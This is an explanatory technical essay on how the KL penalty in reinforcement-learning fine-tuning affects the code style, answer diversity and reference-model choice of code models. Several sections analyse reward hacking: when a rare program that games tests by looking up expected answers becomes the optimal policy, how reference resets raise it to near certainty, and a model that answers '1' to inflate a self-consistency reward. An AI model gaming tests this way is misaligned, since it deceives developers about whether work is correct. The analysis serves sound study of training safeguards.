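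When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer preserves the ratio. The expected reward then depends only on the total probability of passing, and Dymetman points out that every distribution over passing programs attains the maximum. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions near the starting model even without a penalty, but if so, the tendency comes from the training process, not this objective.

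In theory, there is a large difference between no penalty and a very small one. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to programs that pass. Of all the policies that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. A developer could sample from it without any training by drawing programs from the reference model until one passes the tests.

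The penalty also does something that has nothing to do with the style of working code. Let P be the policy's probability of passing and Q the reference model's. The divergence splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + P\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}) + (1-P)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{-}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-}),$$

where D<sub>KL</sub>(P‖Q) compares only the two pass rates, and the plus and minus signs mark the distributions among passing and failing programs. Only the middle part concerns how working programs look. The pass-rate part resists the very improvement that the developer is training for, and the last part ties the policy to the reference model's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same split, with the two distributions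 swapped, to argue for penalizing only changes in the mix of correct answers. Its authors prove that the full penalty always leaves some failures at the optimum if the reference model is imperfect, whereas their version allows every answer to be correct.

### When readable programs fail more often

Keeping the ratio among passing programs does not keep the overall style. Suppose a reference model writes readable programs 60% of the time, but its readable programs fail more often than its convoluted ones. The formula gives these results, in percent:

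| | Readable, passes | Convoluted, passes | Readable, fails | Convoluted, fails | All passing | All readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| β = 1 | 17.9 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 13.2 | 54 | 51 |
| β = 0.5 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 76 | 42 |
| β = 0.2 | 32.8 | 65.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 98 | 34 |
| β = 0.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.99 | 33 |

At β = 0.1, nearly every program passes, but the readable share has fallen from 60% to 33%. The penalty is working as intended, since two thirds of passing programs are convoluted, just as in the reference model. The readable share fell because the policy rarely produces failing programs any more, and most of the reference model's failing programs happened to be readable. Raising β to 1 keeps the readable share at 51%, but only because the policy still produces many failing programs, so just 54% pass.

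At β = 0.1, the divergence is only about 1.2 nats for the whole program, so the penalty subtracts 0.12 from the objective, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. A policy can therefore stay very close to its reference by this measure while its readable share drops by nearly half. Penalizing only changes in the mix of correct answers would not prevent this drop, since the optimum under that penalty also has a readable share of one third.

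Training can also make code more readable, even though no reward or penalty measures readability, if the reference model's readable programs pass more often than its convoluted ones. For example, if the reference model's probabilities were 0.20 for readable programs that pass, 0.10 for convoluted ones that pass, 0.20 for readable ones that fail and 0.50 for convoluted ones that fail, training with a small β would raise the readable share from 40% to 67%.

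Before training begins, developers can check which case they face by sampling programs from the reference model, running the tests, and comparing the style of the programs that pass with that of all the programs. With a small penalty, the optimal model would write in the style of the passing programs. If the trained model's style differs from theirs on the same prompts, something other than selection for passing the tests has changed it.

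### A program that games the tests

The reference model's probability matters more when only one program passes. For example, the reference model might be unable to solve a problem honestly but, once in a million samples, write a program that games the tests by looking up the expected answers. If only this program earns a reward of 1, its odds under the optimal policy are about exp(1/β) divided by a million.

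At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the program's optimal probability is about 2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million and the probability is 99.8%. At β = 0.001, the probability is practically 100%.

The program reaches a probability of one half when the exponential equals a million:

$$e^{1/\beta} = 1{,}000{,}000 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln 1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{13.8} \approx 0.072.$$

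Comparing the penalty with the reward gives the same threshold. A policy that always writes this program has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model, so its penalty is 13.8β. Always gaming the tests scores higher than staying with the reference model when that penalty is smaller than the reward of 1.

A reward of 1 can outweigh a divergence of up to 1/β nats. The β at which the penalty cancels the reward falls slowly as the program gets rarer, from 0.145 for a program that the reference model produces once in a thousand samples to 0.048 for one it produces once in a billion. With β at 0.001, the reward can outweigh a divergence of up to 1,000 nats. Always producing a particular 500-token program requires that much divergence only if the reference model gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of about 14% or less. A penalty this weak therefore rules out very few programs that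 are the only way to earn the reward.

These figures are for the intended penalty. GRPO's usual loss penalizes, on average, the divergence with the two distributions swapped, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive a different optimum for it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Programs with equal rewards again keep their ratio, so the conclusion about style holds for both penalties. The test-gaming program fares much better, however. At β = 0.1 its optimal probability is about 90% instead of 2%, and β has to exceed about 0.5 before it falls below one half.

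The swapped divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), hardly depends on how unlikely a replacement program was under the reference model. If training cuts the combined probability of all other programs from nearly 100% to 5%, the divergence is about 3 nats whether the new program had a reference probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Both penalties limit test gaming much better when honest solutions also pass. If the reference model solves the problem honestly 30% of the time, the honest and test-gaming programs earn the same reward, so their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference model. The test-gaming program then makes up about three in a million passing samples, at any β above zero. The risk is greatest on problems that are too hard for the reference model or whose tests reject correct solutions.

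This distinction may help explain why a β of 0.02 was enough to curb test gaming in *CodeForge-MA*. At that setting, a reward of 1 can offset 50 nats of divergence from the reference model, so the penalty was probably too weak to prevent an exploit when nothing else earned the reward. It could still have favored ordinary solutions over exploits that earned the same reward.

The penalty does not distinguish programs that solve the task from programs that only game the tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that swapping which accepted programs are truly correct leaves the penalized objective and its derivatives unchanged. A limit on the KL divergence therefore limits test gaming only relative to how often the reference model does it. If the reference model already special-cases test inputs, the penalty preserves that behavior too.

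### Why the optimum can concentrate on few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to explain why models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. They argue that even perfect optimization would often produce a policy with little variety, because such a policy is the correct solution to the problem developers have posed.

A small difference in reward can make the trained model strongly favor one answer when the penalty coefficient β is small. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely. This can happen even with a pass-or-fail reward, which gives all passing programs the same score, if the tests are unreliable. Suppose a clear program fails 1% of runs by exceeding the time limit, while a convoluted one always passes. Their expected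 rewards are 0.99 and 1. At β = 0.1, that difference shifts the ratio of their probabilities toward the convoluted program by about 10%, but at β = 0.001 it shifts the ratio by a factor of 22,000.

The other cause applies even when rewards are exactly equal. If one correct answer is much more likely than another under the reference model, it is also much more likely under the optimal policy, and lowering β doesn't change the ratio between them. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer was about 15 times as likely as another both before and after training.

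The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits unequal rewards better than equal ones, because among programs with equal rewards, the optimal policy is exactly as varied as the reference model. That may disappoint people who want a wide range of answers, but a developer who wants code to follow human habits would welcome it if the reference model's passing programs follow those habits.

The ratio formula also gives the size of the bonus needed to change a preference. Two programs become equally likely when

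$$R(y_2) - R(y_1) = \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big).$$

In the four-program example, convoluted passing programs are twice as common as readable ones. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, for readable passing programs would make the two equally common. A bonus of 0.2 would make 79% of passing programs readable. With a weaker penalty, even smaller bonuses have large effects, and so do errors in the tool that measures readability.

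GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to increase variety rather than readability. Their method raises the reward of high-scoring answers that are rare under the reference model, so that all high-scoring answers are equally likely at the optimum. This would worsen code style, because the `lambda` version of `second_largest` would become as common as the clear one. There are far more odd ways to write a working program than customary ones, so a model that chose evenly among them would mostly write odd code.

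In one of their experiments, training also reduced variety more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model had favored. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the two answers would have kept their original ratio of probabilities. So unless the rarer answer's probability was already close to zero, these runs lost variety that the objective would have preserved.

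### A feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of loss. They model the policy as a choice among a few outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of outcome i and A<sub>i</sub> its advantage, then

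$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j.$$

When two outcomes both pass, they have the same advantage A, and the right-hand side becomes A(p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>). While some samples still fail, A is positive, so the more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other. This happens because it appears in more samples and so receives more reinforcement.

In the earlier example without a penalty, readable passing programs start at 10%, convoluted passing programs at 20%, and failures, counted as one outcome, at 70%. Readable programs are therefore one third of the passing ones at the start. By the equation, they are only about 7% of the passing ones once 99% of programs pass. Selecting programs only by whether they pass the tests would have kept the readable share at one third.

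Sinha and colleagues argue that the expected-reward objective itself makes the collapse inevitable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the optimization, noting that pass-or-fail rewards alone don't favor concentration. The algebra supports them, since the objective gives every mix of passing programs the same value. The drift arises because the update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability p. If each outcome's score rose by its advantage alone, the ratio between the probabilities of two passing outcomes would stay the same.

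A KL penalty lowers the objective when the policy drifts from the inherited ratio. Sinha and colleagues regard the penalty as only opposing the drift, and say that it needs careful tuning. How strongly it opposes the drift depends on β. In the example, the ratio of convoluted to readable passing programs rises from 2 to about 14, which changes the gap between their log-ratios by about 2 nats. This gives readable programs a reward advantage of about 0.2 at β = 0.1, but only 0.002 at β = 0.001. The optimum is the same mix in both cases, but with the smaller β the policy may take far longer to return to it than any training run lasts.

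Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the feedback that makes common outcomes more common. Outcomes with equal rewards then become equally common. Like the bonus for rare answers, this restores variety but not the human preference for customary code.

### Measuring the loss of alternative solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested how well the penalty preserves alternatives in practice. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many correct answers, and its checking program determines both whether an answer is right and which solution it represents. It covers five domains: coloring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing short Python functions, solving equations by choosing steps from a menu (MathIR), and choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits (PantryPlan). They measured diversity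 as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. A score of 0 means that the model always repeats one solution.

Training without a penalty usually reduced this diversity. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell in 14 of 15 combinations of domain and training method. In the Python domain, each task is to write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four given numbers. The model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

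The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B also lost variety in the wording of its code. At the start of training, eight answers to the same Python problem contained 7.99 different texts on average. In all five runs without a penalty, the model later repeated a single text for each problem.

The researchers then added a KL penalty toward the initial model, using the 0.5-billion-parameter model and six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared it with a method called replay, which stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. The results at β = 0.3 differed sharply between two domains:

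| Domain | Method | Diversity | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

In PantryPlan, the initial model already had a diversity of 0.91, which the penalty retained, and the model solved slightly more problems than with replay. In MathIR, the penalty preserved a little more diversity than replay, but the model solved only about a quarter as many problems. Part of that gap is due to replay helping the model learn, since two baseline runs with neither method solved 46% on average. But with the strong penalty, the model still solved less than half as many problems as those baselines. On graph coloring, no value of β matched replay's combination of diversity and correctness.

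The formula for the optimum suggests one reason why the same β can be harmless in one domain and harmful in another. At β = 0.3, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of passing by about 28. This raises a reference model's pass rate from 30% to 92%, but from 0.1% to only about 2.7%. A strong penalty thus does the most harm on problems that the reference model rarely solves, which are often the ones for which developers want reinforcement learning.

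These diversity scores don't measure code style. In the Python domain, two functions count as the same solution if they return the same four numbers, however differently they are written. A more diverse model also doesn't necessarily write more readable code. But the experiment does test whether the penalty keeps the reference model's range of correct answers, which preserving style depends on. The penalty kept that range where the reference model started with a wide one and could already solve many of the problems.

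### Why training may stop short of the optimum

A real network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so it cannot adjust the probability of each program separately. Raising the pass rate on one problem also changes how it writes code for others. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, lowering β pushes it toward a few reliable answers.

Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and produces the correct outputs in exactly the same proportions as the reference model. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the network could represent only these two policies, the objective would favor the first when β is above about 0.064. Below that value, the five extra percentage points of correctness would outweigh the loss of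 almost all variety, and the objective would favor the second. The theoretical result that a tiny β preserves the reference model's proportions therefore holds only if the network can reach a perfect pass rate without changing them.

Training also works from samples. A program with a probability of one in a million turns up once in 125,000 groups of eight, on average, so the algorithm may never find the test-gaming program that the formula favors. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a solution's chance of being sampled falls toward zero, so does its expected contribution to the gradient. A readable style that has nearly disappeared from the samples may therefore also fail to return, even if the optimal policy would use it often.

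Finally, a run may end before the policy reaches the optimum. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compared the formula with the behavior of Qwen3.5-9B on two small planning tasks, where the model chose each step from at most 12 options. The tasks were simple enough to count how often the model made each choice before and after training. The predicted and measured changes in probability correlated at 0.76 on one task and 0.89 on the other. However, Song and Zhu had to use a β about 3 to 3.5 times the nominal value to get this agreement, because the policy had moved less far from its starting point than the optimum required.

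If the same factor held for code, a run with a nominal β of 0.05 could behave as if β were 0.15. The test-gaming program would then have a probability below 0.1%, rather than the 99.8% it has under the optimal policy for β = 0.05. Training for longer with the same β could therefore take the program from almost never appearing to appearing almost every time.

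## Which model and which tokens the penalty anchors to

The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded programs, so the penalty preserves human coding norms only as far as the reference model follows them. Developers choose the reference model and sometimes replace it during training. The penalty's effect on code also depends on how much of the output is code, since a reasoning model may write thousands of other tokens first.

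### Pretrained and instruction-tuned references

A pretrained model reproduces both the good and the bad code it learned from. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions from public code, then used it to generate about 551,000 more. A static analyzer, which checks code without running it, flagged 4.98% of the training functions and 5.85% of the generated ones. The researchers then removed the flagged functions and those with syntax errors from the training data and repeated the experiment. The analyzer flagged 2.16% of the new model's functions, and the model's correctness was about the same.

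A KL penalty would tend to preserve the reference model's rate of flaws, which is higher for the first of these models than for the second. Cleaning up the reference model may therefore improve code more than adjusting β. But the result provides little evidence about naming or comments, because 582 of the analyzer's 686 rules concern security, and the researchers stripped inline comments and reformatted all the code before training.

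A pretrained reference is also worse at answering requests, so a penalty toward it discourages some of what instruction tuning taught. An instruction-tuned reference avoids this but has a narrower style, partly because other models often write or select the example answers it is trained on. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting point for several recipes discussed below, is an extreme case. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers from the much larger R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning with test results among its rewards. A penalty toward this model preserves habits it learned from R1's answers, which R1's reinforcement learning may already have shaped.

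### How model code differs from human code

*Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 2,033 problems in both Python and Java, and found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of the 4,066 programs (47%). Among the 2,756 programs that passed every test, 45% had such issues, so selecting the passing programs would barely have improved style for that model. The most common Python issue was a loop that counts through positions where Python offers a more direct form. The researchers ignored warnings about whitespace and naming, and they had no human programs for comparison.

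Later studies with human baselines generally find that models write shorter and simpler code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), every model's functions had roughly half as many lines and independent paths as human functions in every language tested. The models' code also resembled other models' code more than human code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code* (2025) found a smaller gap for CodeLlama-7B, whose code averaged 3.79 paths against 4.50 for human code. The model's code also scored higher on a maintainability index, 67.21 against 57.74, but the index's formula favors short, simple code.

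According to *MultiAIGCD* (2025), people are more likely than models to split a program into several functions, and they sometimes leave several blank lines in a row, which none of the models did. Its comment counts are not a fair comparison because the researchers told the models to omit comments. *code_transformed* (2025) found that most models avoid single-letter variable names and names ending in a digit. Both kinds of name are also becoming rarer in public repositories, possibly because programmers are picking up habits from models. Human norms may therefore change while a frozen reference model stays the same.

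It is less clear whether the models' style is better. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found that model code had fewer bugs, which took less work to fix, but that on competition-level tasks it had structural problems that human solutions did not. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) cites a comparison of 984 programs in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not consistently beat people on maintainability, readability and security. Kadam cites a study of Java code in which all four models produced more code smells (signs of poor design) than professionals did, and the gap grew with task difficulty. Kadam also cites a study that found model code "shorter yet more complicated".

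Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of human code, since a timed contest entry is an easier standard than a professional's reference solution. The studies also use different analyzers and metrics. They do not separate the effects of instruction tuning and pretraining, and some of the newer models may already have been trained on test results. Still, they suggest that a typical instruction-tuned reference model would preserve short functions and descriptive names, which many readers like, but not the full mix of styles that people use.

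### Resetting the reference

The reference model can change during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL's developers found that a penalty toward a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, therefore periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, which resets the divergence to zero and lets the policy move away again.

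NVIDIA describes the same technique in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report that shares authors with ProRL. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions in eight successive runs, with β at only 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the model began improving again. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the running statistics it uses to scale updates, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new reference.

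The need for resets is odd with such a small β, since a reward of 1 can offset 10,000 nats of KL at that setting. One possible explanation is that NVIDIA used the k3 estimator, which occasionally produces enormous values.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for what resets do to the objective. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, the policy after t rounds is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{tR(y)/\beta},$$

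where π<sub>0</sub> is the first model. This is the optimum for a fixed reference with the penalty divided by t. Take again the one-in-a-million program that games the tests and is the only one to earn the reward. With β at 0.2 and a fixed reference, its optimal probability is 0.015%. Resetting after every round changes the outcome:

| Round | Probability of the test-gaming program | Divergence from the current reference (nats) | Divergence from the first model (nats) |
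|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.40 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The penalty on the final divergence would be 2.8 at this β if it were measured from the first model, far more than the reward of 1. With resets, the penalty never exceeds 0.48 in any round. The divergences in the third column add up to only 2.7 nats because each reset means the KL term no longer penalizes the behavior learned so far.

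At the exact optimum, resets do not change the mix of styles among working programs, because each round multiplies the probabilities of programs with equal rewards by the same factor. But actual training can drift, and each reset makes that drift part of the new reference. Suppose the first model writes nine readable working programs for every convoluted one, and each round multiplies the odds of a convoluted one by 1.5. After six rounds, 56% of working programs are convoluted. No round moves the policy more than about 0.02 nats from its current reference, but the final policy is 0.65 nats from the first model. A fixed reference would have kept pulling the policy weakly back toward the original ratio.

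The case for resets is that they allow a stronger penalty in each round. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed reference or no penalty, ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises. Training then stalls for a very long time. With a fixed reference, a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect policy is too weak to prevent this. Resets with a strong penalty avoid the problem, and for most prompts every policy during training produces a best answer at least half as often as the first model did.

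That guarantee covers the total probability of all the best answers, so readable ones could still disappear if other passing programs replaced them. The proof of stalling also works only if some rewards fall between the best and the worst. On a single problem with a pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is the probability of passing, so the average cannot rise while that probability falls. NVIDIA's code reward was the pass rate, which allows intermediate scores.

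Resets may also work better in practice than a fixed reference with a weaker penalty, even when both have the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose β shrank to β/i in round i. Resets did better, and the researchers think this is because the penalty holds the policy near the good region found in the previous round. When the goal is to preserve the original model's abilities, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, instead recommends keeping the first reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. That advice is better suited to preserving code style, since a reset discards the only model that still has the original habits.

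### A slowly averaged reference

Resets move the reference in jumps. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move it a little after every update, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, θ<sub>ref</sub> for the reference model's, and η is a number just below 1. If η is 0.99 and the penalty pulls the policy only weakly, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. After 1,000 updates, the first model's parameters have a weight of 0.004% in the average. The penalty then mainly limits how fast the policy changes, and the policy can still move arbitrarily far from the first model if it moves slowly enough.

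Zhang and Ba also derive a limit on the penalty's strength. The learning rate times β times the largest curvature of the KL divergence must stay below 1 + η, or the gap between policy and reference grows out of control. Their moving reference, combined with a more precise KL estimate, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. These accuracy scores don't measure whether the model's writing stayed close to its original style.

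### Several references at once

A developer could also combine a pretrained reference with an instruction-tuned one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the best policy when the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from several references:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{R(y)/\beta}\prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

where the weights α<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. The product is a weighted geometric mean, so the policy behaves as if it had a single reference that blends the others. If a pretrained model chooses `distinct` over `s` 40% of the time and an instruction-tuned model does so 90% of the time, their odds are 2/3 and 9. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 6, or about 2.4, so the blend chooses `distinct` 71% of the time.

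A geometric mean strongly reduces the probability of anything that one of the references almost never produces. A program with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a thousand under the other gets about one in 32,000, before rescaling. Averaging the two probabilities would give about one in 2,000. Combining references could therefore discourage test gaming that only one of them has learned, but it could also suppress good behavior that only one has learned. Each extra reference also takes memory and another pass over every sample.

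### Eight thousand reasoning tokens and two hundred code tokens

The penalty usually applies to every token the policy writes, whichever reference the developer chooses. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. If the reasoning takes 8,000 tokens and the program 200, code makes up only 2.4% of the penalized tokens.

When code makes up only a small share of an answer's tokens, the penalty on each code token stays as strong relative to the reward, because GRPO divides both terms by the length of the whole answer. But a developer watching the average divergence could easily miss a large change in how the model writes programs. If code is 2.4% of the tokens and diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, while the reasoning does not diverge, the average over the whole answer is only 0.0024 nats per token.

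Penalizing the reasoning tokens also limits how large β can be. Suppose that solving a problem reliably requires a shift of 0.05 nats per token throughout the answer. Over 8,000 reasoning tokens this adds up to 400 nats, so β must be below 0.0025 for a reward of 1 to outweigh the penalty on the reasoning. At that setting, a stylistic change that adds 20 nats in the code subtracts 0.05 from the objective. For a model that writes only the 200 code tokens, the same shift per token adds up to 10 nats, and β could be as high as 0.1. The stylistic change would then subtract 2, twice the reward for passing.

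The penalty on the code tokens can also miss a change of style when the model reasons first, because the reference model computes each token's probability given everything the policy has already written. Many models draft the program while reasoning. For example, a reference model might draft the `lambda` version of `second_largest` in 10% of its chains of thought and usually copy its draft into the answer. If the policy learns to draft the `lambda` version every time and copies it as often as the reference would, the code tokens incur no penalty, and the entire penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, falls on the reasoning tokens.

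### Is it cheaper to change the answer than the reasoning?

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that a penalty summed over tokens favors changing the answer over changing the reasoning. With k3, each changed token adds to the penalty. If each adds 0.5 nats, changing all 200 code tokens in the answer adds 100 nats, while changing all 8,000 reasoning tokens adds 4,000. When the reward depends only on the answer, training should therefore change the short answer and leave the long reasoning mostly alone.

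The argument assumes that a model can earn the reward by changing only its answer. This was true in the setting Ye and colleagues studied, where the model trains without correct answers and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. In one run with this reward, a small model learned to answer "1" to nearly every mathematics problem, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

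Tests also check only the final program, but one stock program cannot pass the tests for many different problems. The argument applies to code mainly when a model can game the tests without changing its reasoning. It gives no reason to expect training to change the style of a working program, since a change in style does not increase the reward.

It also assumes that better reasoning requires changing a large fraction of the reasoning tokens. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning come mostly from relatively few tokens where the reasoning could take different directions. Changing 20 of those at 0.5 nats each would add 10 nats to the KL divergence, much less than rewriting the program would.

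Penalizing each token for the divergence of all later tokens would change these penalties, because an early reasoning token's penalty would then cover more than 8,000 later tokens. Zhang and Ba advise against this for reasoning models and prefer a separate penalty for each token, because the sequences are long and the rewards are reliable. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, got more accurate models with the k1 estimate of KL in the reward.

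### Penalties that depend on the token

Some recipes vary the penalty within an answer. Archer, proposed by Liu, Wang and colleagues, sorts tokens by entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It removes the KL penalty and loosens clipping for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each answer, and uses a β of 0.001 for the rest. The aim is to let the model explore different lines of reasoning while keeping its factual knowledge.

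The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and varied β, the weight of the penalty, on low-entropy (predictable) tokens. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, was 26.6% with no penalty on these tokens, 29.4% with β at 0.001 and 26.2% with β at 0.005. Without the penalty, the model's entropy fell quickly and it began to repeat itself.

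Entropy may be a poor guide to which tokens need protection to preserve style. An 80–20 choice between the names `distinct` and `s` has an entropy of 0.50 nats, while a closing bracket that the policy expects with 99% probability has an entropy of 0.06. Archer may therefore exempt tokens that determine names and structure, while the penalty constrains punctuation that was unlikely to change anyway. In an answer of 8,200 tokens, Archer exempts 1,640, more than eight times the length of the program. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show what happened to names and structure.

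*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) varies the KL penalty by token to shorten the chain of thought. The method keeps the usual coefficient β on tokens it classifies as essential to the reasoning. Once an answer exceeds its length limit, the method removes the KL penalty from redundant tokens and adds a separate term that discourages them.

In their analysis, Ye and colleagues exclude the answer tokens from both the reward's gradient and the KL penalty, so that the model can improve only through its reasoning. In a programming task the answer is the program, so if the same tokens were excluded, no KL penalty would apply directly to the code. Theடcode's token probabilities could still change, because the network uses the same parameters for reasoning and code.

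In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) vary the reward instead. They train a small instruction-tuned Qwen coder with PPO, applying the KL penalty at every token but spreading the test reward over the code tokens alone. They also trace each linter warning to the tokens responsible. The share of basic Python problems solved in one attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. They did not test the KL penalty separately, so its contribution is unknown.

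To protect code style, a developer might instead use a larger penalty coefficient for the program than for the reasoning, such as 0.1 on code and 0.0025 on reasoning. The 20-nat stylistic change would again incur a penalty of 2. But if the policy moved the choice of style into a draft, as in the `lambda` example, those 2.3 nats would fall on reasoning tokens and incur a penalty of only about 0.006. To prevent this, the larger coefficient would also have to apply to code drafted within the chain of thought.

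## Why reasoning recipes weakened or dropped the penalty

A developer can give code a larger β than reasoning only if the recipe includes a KL penalty, and many recent recipes omit it. Between early 2024 and mid-2025, β in published recipes for reasoning models fell from 0.04 to 0.001, and then often to zero. Developers cited accuracy, compute and the kind of reward, mostly when training models to solve mathematics problems. None of these reasons concerns code style, so a developer who wants to preserve style has to check how far each one applies.

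### From 0.04 to zero

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings that reproduce published recipes in TRL, its library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The table combines these settings with the values already given for *DeepSeekMath* and NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*. INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on computers supplied by contributors around the world. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, and Lite PPO is a simplified PPO without a value model.

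| Recipe | β | Divergence that a reward of 1 can offset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | 25 nats |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| Scaling Up RL | 0.0001 | 10,000 nats |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO, Lite PPO | 0 | No limit |

DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics, code and logic with a KL coefficient β one fortieth of DeepSeekMath's. It also clipped updates much more loosely than most recipes, which set ε to about 0.2. Hugging Face quotes a value of 10 from the R1 paper. At that value, a token's probability could rise elevenfold on one batch before clipping took effect. The lower limit, 1 − 10, never applied because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

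TRL now leaves the penalty out by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation explains that studies such as Open-Reasoner-Zero found the KL term inessential for training with GRPO, and that leaving it out has become common practice, as in Dr. GRPO and DAPO. TRL records the divergence from the reference model only when β is above zero, so a developer who accepts the default gets no measurement of how far the model has drifted.

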